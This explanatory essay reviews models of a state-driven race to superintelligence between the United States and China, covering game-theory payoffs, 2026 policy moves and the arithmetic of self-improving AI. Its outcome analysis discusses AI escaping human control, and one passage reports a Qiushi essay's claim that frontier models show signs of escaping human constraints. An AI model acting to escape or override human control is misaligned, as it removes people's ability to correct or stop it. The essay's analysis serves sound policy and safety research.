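# Modelling how geopolitics reshapes AI development when international coordination is absent

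## What the models assume, and the terms they use

Researchers who study the geopolitics of artificial intelligence (AI) ask how states compete and cooperate over the technology, and how it changes the balance of power among them. Some ask more narrowly what states would do about advanced AI without international coordination, and where that would lead. They draw on arms race studies, game theory and forecasts of technical progress. Because no race to build advanced AI has yet finished, they use models, in which they make explicit assumptions about technology and governments and work out how states would then behave.

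Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens (2025) argue in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* that, without an agreement to stop them, the strongest states will race to develop AI. The race ends with one state dominating all others, a war between major powers, or AI that humans can no longer control. How much of this follows depends on how the terms are defined.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, though the exact threshold varies between papers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) uses the most competent humans as its standard. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American research institute RAND, requires that AGI be able to replace human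 thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance. It also assumes that AGI breaks sharply with existing AI and brings rewards of a different order. AGI can then be modelled as a prize that one country wins at a definite moment, which is convenient, though real progress may be much smoother.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some experts use the term only for a system that surpasses the combined intelligence of humanity, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reports in its survey of expert opinion. Most of the race models concern ASI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that this is because the case for a sudden military advantage is clearest with ASI, whereas a state could profit from AGI by spreading it through its economy, whether or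 not it led in developing it. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that reaching ASI a week before China would not automatically make the United States supreme, because that depends on the gap in capability between them.

In this literature, a superpower is a state that can both compete at the frontier of AI and fight a major war, which in practice means the United States and China. A middle power has real economic, technical or military weight but cannot win a race to ASI alone. Russia counts as a middle power despite its nuclear arsenal, as do Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, which supply things that AI developers cannot yet do without. The models assume that there are only two superpowers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, warns that development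 may spread to more countries. Chatham House, a London institute, expects that high defence spending could help smaller countries build their own AI industries, which may lead to a more multipolar order. Models with two racers would need reworking if more countries joined the race.

International coordination means mechanisms between states that could prevent or limit dangerous AI development. Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens assume that states establish no mechanism capable of preventing it. According to *The Closing Window*, a mechanism is capable of this only if states believe that others will detect violations and respond to them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that aims to meet this condition. The United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards ASI, and each would check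 the other's compliance by its own means. An executive council, with the two countries as its initial members, would govern the arrangement.

Much of what is called cooperation would not count as coordination. Summit statements impose no limits, and companies' published safety commitments do not bind governments. Export controls on chips are better seen as moves within the race, because one state imposes them on another without its consent. Talks on AI between the United States and China have so far produced no binding limits. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign in June of an arms control agreement and judged that nothing meaningfully regulates the superpowers' race. The no-coordination assumption therefore fits the world up to December 2026, though the model does not predict that this will continue.

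### The model, premise by premise

One can set out the argument of *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* as six premises.

1. **AI capability outweighs other sources of power.** A state with much better AI can turn it into weapons, defences and industrial output, and this comes to matter more than population, territory or alliances.
2. **Automated AI research widens the lead.** Automated AI research means AI systems doing most of the work of designing, training and improving further AI systems. Once they have taken over the steps that hold research back, the state with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, and the trailing state falls further behind.
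3. **A large enough lead gives a decisive strategic advantage.** This is superiority so great that its holder could dominate all other actors and none could stop it. Against a nuclear power, it would have to include some way of defeating or disabling the other side's means of retaliation.
4. **States see this and race.** Governments fund, protect or direct the work, whoever carries it out, because each wants the advantage for itself and fears it in a rival's hands.
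5. **A trailing state may attack.** If progress is easy to predict, or the leader fails to hide its programme, the trailing state will at some point see that it is about to lose for good and has one last chance to act. Such an attack is preventive if it aims to stop a rival from becoming too strong later, and pre-emptive if it answers a threat that seems imminent.
6. **Control may fail.** Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. With systems strong enough to defeat a superpower, there would be no second try.

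The three outcomes depend on the last two possibilities. If no one attacks and control holds, the leader gains unchallengeable dominance. If a trailing state attacks, the result is a highly destructive war between major powers. If control fails, humanity dies out or permanently loses its say over its own future, whichever state built the AI. Secrecy changes the odds of these outcomes but does not add a better one. A leader that hides its programme well gives its rival less reason to attack, but dominance and loss of control both remain possible.

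Other authors who start from similar premises identify similar dangers. Rendall and colleagues list being overtaken by a rival, setting off a war, and losing control of AI. Katzke and Futerman add a danger within the winning state, which the phrase "one state's dominance" leaves out. The few people in charge of an ASI would also hold a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens. That would make a coup far easier, so a democracy could win the race and then stop being a democracy.

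Amadori and his co-authors assume that coordination fails, so their list of outcomes does not include a negotiated deal. The omission is not evidence of how likely a deal is. By contrast, AI 2027, a written scenario in which China trails the United States by a few months as ASI approaches, concludes that such a race ends in war, a deal or effective surrender.

Middle powers appear in the model mostly as bystanders that can bet on a patron, a strategy the authors call the Vassal's Wager. The authors separately consider the case in which AI progress levels off before AI could decide a war between superpowers or escape human control. For that case, they list risks, such as mass manipulation, but give no detailed forecast.

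### Why fast progress is supposed to make forecasting easier

Amadori and his co-authors argue that a world of rapid AI progress is easier to forecast than most. Forecasting the rivalry between two great powers over twenty years ordinarily requires estimates of economic growth, demography, alliances, military spending and the temperament of future leaders, and errors in any of these spoil the forecast. But once AI has automated the bottlenecks of AI research, they argue, every strategically important capability depends on a single factor, how good an actor's strongest AI is at AI research. A forecaster would then need to know who is ahead on that measure and whether anything will interrupt the race.

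The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, but it is easy only within the scenario. Suppose someone gives each of four steps an 80% chance, provided the earlier ones have happened: AI automates AI research, the lead then widens, the wide lead overcomes nuclear deterrence, and governments act on this. The chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. These figures are only an illustration, but a person can find every step likely and still think the full scenario will probably never happen.

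Experts disagree about the steps. Kritik Bakis' *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) leaves three questions open: whether AI is heading for superintelligence or for something more uneven, whether rivals can quickly copy a breakthrough, and whether China is determined to win at the frontier. Two answers to each question make eight possible worlds, and the one-factor argument fits the one where superintelligence comes, copying is hard and China races. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* sorts expert opinion into three camps. Adherents of the dominance doctrine expect the first state with ASI to overpower the rest, while adherents of the extinction doctrine expect ASI to escape everyone's control. These two camps largely agree about the speed of progress but disagree about control, and the race model allows for both views. Adherents of the replacement doctrine,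 among them the AI researcher Yann LeCun, think that AI will take over many human tasks without overturning the basic rules of economics and geopolitics. If they are right, the factors that the model sets aside matter again.

The claim is also awkward because if researchers can easily foresee how the race will end, the losing government probably can too, and the authors say that such foresight provokes an attack.

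### Games, payoffs and equilibria

Several researchers have modelled the decision to race using game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game has players, strategies open to each player, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how good each combination of strategies is for each player. A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a combination in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy, though the result may not be good for any of them.

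In the game that Abraham and colleagues built at RAND, two countries each choose between a baseline strategy and an accelerated one, which is faster but gives less priority to reducing risk. Each chooses without knowing the other's choice. The two choices together determine each country's chance of reaching AGI first, and the country that does so receives a different payoff from the other. The game assumes that exactly one country will develop AGI, so "cooperation" can only mean that both proceed with more care. Katzke and Futerman use the word to mean that neither country builds ASI.

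Arguments about AI races mostly rely on two games. One is the prisoner's dilemma, which *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (RAND, 2025) traces to work at RAND in the 1950s. It is named after two captured partners in crime, who can each stay silent or betray the other in the hope of going free. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 blog post, presents it as a nuclear arms race. Building weapons costs 1, and a state that builds them alone can take 2 from its rival. State A's payoff comes first in each cell of the table.

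| Prisoner's dilemma | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A refrains** | 0, 0 | −2, 1 |
| **A builds** | 1, −2 | −1, −1 |

If B refrains, A gets 1 by building and 0 by refraining. If B builds, A gets −1 by building and −2 by refraining. Building is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B. The only equilibrium is therefore that both build and get −1, although both would prefer the 0 they would get if both refrained.

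In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side prefers restraint as long as the other is restrained. Katzke and Futerman use these payoffs.

| Trust dilemma | B restrains itself | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains itself** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A does best to do the same, because restraint is then worth 10 to A and racing is worth 2. If B races, A does best to race, because racing is then worth 1 and restraint 0. There are two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and which one the states reach depends on what each expects of the other. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* to A and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is therefore better whenever *p* is above 1/9, or about 11%. The threshold is this low because the table gives mutual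 restraint a much higher payoff than any other outcome, but nobody has measured the real payoffs.

Raising just the payoff for racing alone from 2 to 12 turns this game into the other, in which racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. The disagreement over which game describes AI is therefore largely about whether a government would rather win by racing alone than have neither side race.

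Without coordination, states can end up racing in both a prisoner's dilemma and a trust dilemma. To stop the race in a prisoner's dilemma, an agreement has to change the payoffs, for instance by punishing whoever breaks it. In a trust dilemma, it may be enough for each side to see reliably that the other is keeping its word.

### Conditional models, forecasts and recommendations

The model by Amadori and his co-authors is conditional. It describes which outcomes are likely if no effective coordination exists and AI develops in a certain way. A forecast gives a date or a probability without such conditions. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave a 50% chance that AI could outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, and they add that estimates of the time until AGI have since fallen fast. A scenario describes one possible future. *The future of AI*, from the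 Centre for Future Generations (CFG) in Brussels, describes five, from a new AI winter to an intelligence explosion, so that officials can test policies against all of them.

A recommendation also requires a judgement about which risks are worth running, so people who share a model can recommend different policies. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, believes that ASI would bring decisive military advantage and wants the United States to get it first. Katzke and Futerman accept that premise for the sake of argument but conclude that the United States should seek an agreement with China, because technology that powerful would give a rival reason to attack, and losing control of it would be catastrophic even for the country that got it first.

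Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens openly want states to prevent ASI. Their follow-up paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes a binding agreement with trade restrictions and escalating penalties for states that pursue dangerous AI research outside it. According to the conference version of *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori and Miotti work at ControlAI, a London group that campaigns against building superintelligence, and Behrens and Alfour work at the AI company Conjecture. This doesn't make their argument wrong, but it is a reason to look hardest at the points where the model rules out milder outcomes, such as a trailing state keeping up by copying.

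The premise that states will race can already be partly checked, because no binding agreement exists today. Rendall and colleagues find that China is not obviously talking or behaving, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat the United States to ASI. If that is right, the lack of an agreement is not enough to start the kind of race the model describes, and governments must also come to believe that ASI is worth racing for.

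## State-sponsored racing between the United States and China

### What makes a contest a race

For these models, a contest over AI is a race if three conditions hold. Both sides are trying to build ASI. Whoever builds it first wins a prize that the other side cannot also have. And each side adjusts its effort to what it believes the other is doing, so news of a rival's progress leads it to spend more, accept more risk or try harder to slow the rival down. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, which covers almost any rivalry over AI, because the models' predictions follow only if governments find coming second unacceptable.

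Ordinary industrial competition has no finish line. The second-largest carmaker can do very well, and carmakers will compete again next year with new models. An arms build-up has no finish line either, though it is harder to tell apart from a race because states that stockpile missiles respond to each other. Neither state reaches a point at which the other's missiles stop mattering, and the one with the smaller arsenal can still deter an attack.

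One way to test for the third condition is to ask what a state would do if it learned that its rival had given up. Suppose each of two states would spend $100 billion a year on AI regardless of the other, plus a fraction *r* of whatever the other spends. Each then ends up spending 100/(1 − *r*) billion dollars. If *r* is 0.5, each spends $200 billion and would cut that by half if the other stopped spending. If *r* is 0.1, each spends about $111 billion and would cut only about $11 billion. Nobody has measured *r* for AI. Total spending is a poor measure of how hard two states are racing, because American firms would build many of their data centres for paying customers even if China had none.

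It is also hard to define what winning would mean. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five AI races between the United States and China, among them the races to innovate, to bring AI into the armed forces and the economy, and to shape the technology that the rest of the world uses. A country can lead in one while trailing in another. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, wants anyone who claims a lead to specify whether it works outside a benchmark, is large enough to defeat the other side's countermeasures, and will outlast the next model release. These questions are a problem for people who judge the outcome by today's leaderboards, but less of a problem for Amadori and his co-authors, who expect ASI to bring all the other leads with it.

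### How governments take part

Governments can support a race without running it, most mildly through subsidies such as grants, cheap electricity or public investment funds. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives in April that robotics and other physical uses of AI are a key target of China's new $138 billion venture capital fund. Subsidies alone are weak evidence of racing, since governments also subsidise farms and film studios. Export controls are better evidence, because a state that forbids its companies to sell to a rival gives up revenue to hold the rival back, which makes sense mainly if relative position matters.

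State-level security means that a government guards research secrets, data centres and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as closely as it guards weapon designs. A leading country that neglects this may soon lose its lead, because a rival that steals the weights can catch up with little effort. A government can also tell private laboratories what to build, whom to serve and when to release a model. In a full national project, the government sets the goal, pays for the work and pools the country's researchers and equipment, as the United States did to build the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project.

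The US government has moved towards directing AI development, but its efforts are rather disorderly and fall far short of a national project. The Chinese commentator Zhou Li (周力, 2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* ("From technological change to global governance"), writes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has pressed leading AI companies to discuss placing about 5% of their equity in a vehicle of the government's choosing. The Defense Department, meanwhile, has labelled one of those companies, Anthropic, a "supply chain risk". Zhou takes this as a sign that the government is divided over who should control AI. In September 2026 President Trump also announced a voluntary accord with technology leaders on keeping AI in check, according to *Ranh giới mong manh* (2026), on the Vietnamese news site Báo Mới.

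### Is the United States racing to ASI?

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. This would have been a fully state-sponsored race, with a defined goal and the government in charge. The Trump administration's AI action plan of July 2025 had "Winning the Race" in its title, but it described something closer to industrial competition with a military side than to a sprint for ASI. It relied on private companies, promised them lighter regulation and faster construction of data centres, and aimed to spread American AI abroad. According to the plan, the country with the largest AI ecosystem will win because it will set global standards.

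Trump's own language suggests something more absolute. The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) reports that he declared on 13 September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins". After meeting Xi Jinping in November, he repeated the line with "SI", short for "super intelligence", in place of "AI". He did not mean ASI as the race models define it. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), he prefers the term for AI in general because he thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. His slogan therefore shows that he believes there is a prize for coming first, but not what he thinks the winner will have built. He has also dismissed warnings that AI threatens human existence as "a hoax". A president who expected machines able to overpower China would have some reason to take those warnings seriously, although it is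 possible to believe that ASI is near and will be perfectly obedient.

Export controls are the strongest evidence that the US government adjusts its effort in response to its rival. It has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since 2022. On 16 November 2026, three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Yet The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that China can still buy Nvidia's second-tier chip, the H200, under licence. A government convinced that the first state with ASI would dominate the world would be unlikely to sell its rival the second-best chips. One can defend the sales as a way to keep Chinese developers dependent on American hardware, but that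 strategy suits a long rivalry, and a race to ASI might be short. Commercial interests also strongly influence US policy. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*).

Some chips also get past the controls. *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* recounts that prosecutors have charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer, with helping to send servers containing advanced Nvidia chips to Chinese customers. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched its leading American rivals, a White House official accused it of obtaining Nvidia chips illegally and using them remotely through Thailand. The Chinese government disputes this. A bill now before Congress would restrict such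 remote access. The smuggling cases suggest that some Chinese buyers want the best chips badly enough to break American law, but the chips could be for anything from customer service to weapons.

The most explicit rule for matching effort to a rival came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. His September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" warned that AI could threaten humanity and promised to slow his company's most advanced work. But he argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He wrote that those projects would run risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and that even if they avoided disaster, they could then dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

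Taken literally, Amodei's rule limits how much American companies can slow down out of caution. With a six-month lead, they could stop for six months or work at half speed for a year before China caught up. This assumes that Chinese companies keep the same pace whatever the Americans do. If part of their progress comes from copying American models, they would slow down too, and the Americans could slow down for longer. If the lead is smaller than American companies think, they may already have slowed down as much as the rule allows.

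In his reply to Amodei, Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he argues that Amodei asserts, without demonstrating, that a lead in AI would bring military domination. Turning a better model into drones takes minerals, factories, trained engineers and organised military units, and China is strong in manufacturing. Bauschard also accuses Amodei of fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that China's AI will stay obedient. This is not quite fair, since Amodei first raises the risk that China loses control of its AI, and presents domination only as the danger that remains if it does not. Bauschard is more convincing when he points out that Chinese leaders have no more reason to trust an American lead than Amodei has to trust a Chinese one, and asks how China would react to the overwhelming lead that Amodei wants for the United States.

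The US government therefore meets two of the three conditions fairly well. It believes there is a prize for being first, and it reacts to China. But American companies set the goal of building ASI themselves, and the government has so far only sought to keep them ahead.

### What China is after

Chan told the House committee that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology across manufacturing, health care, science, education and government, rather than to build AGI, and that their main programme for this is "AI Plus". They and most of the country's AI industry concentrate on making models efficient, getting people to use them, and putting AI into robots, vehicles and devices.

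Spending is consistent with this. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft alone spent about $80 billion in 2025, and four American companies together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Chan concludes that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if the only thing that mattered were a race to AGI based on computing power. The leading Chinese companies also let anyone download their model weights, which would be strange if the models were meant to secure world dominance. Releasing the weights can still make commercial sense. Zhou notes that free weights and low prices threaten American companies that depend on selling access to closed models.

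This evidence is ambiguous because a state that lacks the means to race quickly may look like one that is not racing. Chan himself attributes China's priorities partly to policy and partly to a shortage of chips and capital. A laboratory short of chips would probably pursue efficiency whatever its ultimate goal.

China's effort to make its own chips can also be read in two ways. Chan describes it as a "Manhattan Project-like" programme, and it is the nearest thing to a national project on either side. It sped up after the first Trump administration blocked Huawei from having its chips made in Taiwan and the Biden administration restricted exports of AI chips in 2022. Nvidia held at least 90% of the Chinese market for AI chips before 2023, whereas domestic chips held 41% in 2025. The effort is certainly a response to a rival, but its goal is self-sufficiency, which a country would want whether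 it was preparing to build ASI or to keep services such as hospitals running without American permission.

The chip programme is only weak evidence that the Chinese government is quietly racing to ASI, because China would probably pursue it either way. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst puts the chance of a secret race at 20%, and thinks a crash programme in chips is 90% likely if China is racing and 80% likely if it is not. Learning of the programme should raise the analyst's estimate only to 22%. Bessent's remark that China has ordered few H200s is more informative, because a racing government would want every chip it could get. If small orders are 20% likely when a state is racing and 60% likely when it is not, the estimate falls from 22% to about 9%. It should not fall much further, since China's military AI programmes are highly secretive.

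People in China seem to be paying more attention to where AI might lead. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a LessWrong post, reports that the company Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, "a very plain idea". The writer's impression is that Chinese companies now take AGI seriously but not yet ASI.

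On 16 November 2026, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published Qing Yuan's (青原, 2026) *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in an outlet this authoritative. Some readers may still take the essay as the journal's own view, with no change of policy behind it, and it does not call for a slowdown.

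In the essay, Qing Yuan treats artificial superintelligence (ASI) as a shared danger that no country can manage alone, and complains that certain countries have damaged trust with repeated unilateral export controls. The essay does not present ASI as a prize, and it should not be counted as evidence of a race. But leaders who fear an intelligence explosion will also notice what a country in control of one could do. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI and then race for it. The fear that Qing Yuan expresses could lead China to race or to negotiate.

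Other influential figures in China are much less worried. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that development comes first and that fears should not hold it back. He would restrict only systems that might exceed the limits of their design or change their own goals, according to Sia.ru's *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ* ("Chinese experts see no need to slow AI development"). Chinese authorities dismissed Amodei's essay as "fearmongering", although The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had already been preparing for some of the same risks.

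### Who gains from calling it a race

Many people in Washington talk as if the United States and China were both trying to build ASI, though it is unclear whether either government has set out to build it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this belief largely to companies that profited from it. In 2018, after a scandal over the misuse of Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told senators that restricting American work on areas such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, warned a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more than the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In January 2025, the day after attending Trump's inauguration, Wang ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the new president that America must win "the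 AI War".

Defence contractors used the story of a race with China to argue for contracts, social media companies used it to argue against regulation, and Anthropic used it to argue for tighter chip controls. Aschenbrenner, whose essay called for a trillion-dollar build-out to beat China, started a hedge fund shortly after publishing it. The fund now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

Companies' motives are a good reason to check what they say about China, but don't make it false. China's State Council did publish a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The article concedes that some advocates of the race story sincerely believe it. It also discloses that Transformer's main funder, then called Open Philanthropy, supported some of the think tanks that the article credits with shaping American chip policy.

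The events of September 2026 also fit the argument badly. Anthropic promised to slow down and OpenAI pledged similar measures, but the president told American companies not to slow down. Wang, by then chief AI officer at Meta, wrote in November that it was "hard to imagine" people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. Companies may well have helped persuade the US government to race, but by 2026 it no longer needed their encouragement.

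*The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) explains how belief in an AI race sustains itself. Claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, which officials then cite as proof that the race exists. The paper compares how US officials, Chinese state media and internet users in both countries discussed the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 after its release in January 2025. DeepSeek had trained the model on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US export rules. US officials took its success as proof that the controls had gaps and needed tightening, while Chinese state media took it as proof that the blockade had failed and that sanctions only push Chinese firms to innovate.

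Each turn of this cycle raises *r* in the earlier arithmetic, so two states could slide into a race that neither had planned. Liu and Widder go further and deny that the commentary merely describes an existing race. That seems too strong, because chip bans and data centres are real, whatever led to them, and a Chinese planner has to respond to them.

### Talks without limits

The two governments have talked about AI on and off since 2024. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May of that year. Some months later, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it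 remarkable that the world's two leading AI powers then went more than two years without another official dialogue. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new one.

Expectations for the talks were low. The consultant Paul Triolo thought that officials might start by trying to agree on definitions of basic terms such as "frontier model", according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. When Xi visited Washington in late September, the two sides agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and said that both countries had adopted the term, but Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Before the summit,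 Trump had written that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the two presidents ended their talks without a formal AI agreement.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on some "joint guardrails". Bessent gave a more specific account, saying that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. No written statement from the talks includes this understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. According to the Chinese account, Xi told Trump that the two countries should make sure AI stays under human control. TechRadar's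 *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. They have yet to decide which operations count as major, or how much human participation is enough.

Even a precise and well-monitored version of the understanding would not limit the race. It would restrict what armed forces may let AI decide, but both countries could comply while building AI as capable as they liked. Bessent made the same distinction when he insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that the United States "must stay ahead".

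None of this contradicts the no-coordination assumption, since the two governments have not agreed on any way to check each other's work or any penalty for taking it too far. The assumption is less reliable for war. An incident channel cannot prevent anyone from building ASI, but it could help one government convince the other that a cyberattack came from a runaway AI agent and was not deliberate. That would make an accidental war less likely even if the race continued.

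A binding agreement on AI does not look close. Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Qiushi's *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026) ("Working together to build a just and reasonable global AI governance system"), published on 27 November, supports red lines for safety but proposes that countries first build trust on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health monitoring. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry has threatened countermeasures against the latest chip restrictions. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

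## Whether the leader's advantage grows when AI does AI research

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at intellectual work would be better at designing machines, and would therefore set off an "intelligence explosion". This feedback loop underlies recursive self-improvement, but the race models also require an assumption about who improves fastest. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the best AI produces the fastest improvements in AI, so the leader's margin over its rival can only grow.

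The leader's advantage does not necessarily grow when AI speeds up AI research, because the trailing state's AI speeds up its research too. If both states go through the same feedback loop, the trailing state may still reach each milestone the same length of time after the leader as before.

### A lead in time and a lead in capability

The leader's advantage can be measured in time, as how long the trailing state will need to reach the leader's present level, or in capability, as how much better the leader's AI is at a given moment. One can stay fixed while the other changes enormously.

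Suppose two states follow the same path, with one a year behind, and neither copies the other. If capability doubles every year, the leader's AI is always twice as capable as the follower's, even though the absolute gap between them grows.

Now suppose that capability *x* grows according to d*x*/d*t* = *x*². An AI that is twice as capable then improves four times as fast, or twice as fast in percentage terms. With *t* in years, one solution is 1/(10 − *t*) for the leader and 1/(11 − *t*) for the follower, who always stays one year behind. Their capabilities start at 0.1 and about 0.09, a ratio of 1.1. After nine years they are 1 and 0.5, and after 9.9 years they are 10 and about 0.9, a ratio of 11.

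In a third case, capability nearly doubles every year at first but levels off at a ceiling of 100. The leader's capability is 100/(1 + 2⁵⁻ᵗ) and the follower's is 100/(1 + 2⁶⁻ᵗ). The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's in all three cases.

| Years elapsed | Doubling every year | d*x*/d*t* = *x*² | Growth towards a ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.1 | 1.97 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
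| 9 | 2 | 2 | 1.06 |
| 9.9 | 2 | 11 | 1.03 |

The leader's margin therefore grows only if better AI improves faster in percentage terms. Even then, most of the widening comes very late. In the middle case, the ratio equals 1 plus the time lead divided by the time left until year 10, when the formula goes to infinity. A state with a seven-month lead would be twice as capable as its rival seven months before that date, and eleven times as capable three weeks before it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) expects any such curve to stop fitting reality before it reaches infinity. If it stops fitting a year before then, a one-year lead never makes a state more than twice as capable as its rival.

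Another problem is that the ratios depend on the scale used to measure capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI capability has no good scale, meaning one on which each extra unit is always the same amount of improvement. Ord points out that chess players' Elo ratings are the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, so the same progress in chess programs is steady on one scale and exponential on the other. In the doubling example, one could count the doublings instead. The leader would then score *t* and the follower *t* − 1, and the ratio between them would shrink towards 1, although only the scale had changed. Measuring the lead in months avoids this difficulty, since it requires only a judgement about which AI is better, but it doesn't show what the lead is worth, for instance in a war.

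### What decides which curve applies

Ord derives the three kinds of growth from a standard model in economics. Let *A* be the efficiency of AI software and *L* the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = δ · *L*^λ · *A*^(1 − β)

where δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for duplicated work, so that twice as many researchers make less than twice as much progress. The term β allows for good ideas becoming harder to find. Once AI does all the research, labour equals computing power *C* multiplied by *A*, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more artificial researchers. Putting *CA* in place of *L* gives

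d*A*/d*t* = δ · *C*^λ · *A*^(1 + λ − β)

If λ is larger than β, the last exponent is above 1 and growth resembles the *x*² case. If they are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, growth is slower than exponential and the leader's relative advantage shrinks, even with no ceiling. With an exponent of one half, for example, capability grows as the square of time. A leader one year ahead would be four times as capable as its rival in year two but only 1.23 times as capable in year ten.

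Researchers estimate λ/β by dividing the past growth rate of software quality by the growth rate of research effort. The loop speeds up if this ratio, which they call the returns to research, is above one. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, concludes from past estimates that the ratio could be below one but has a good chance of being above it.

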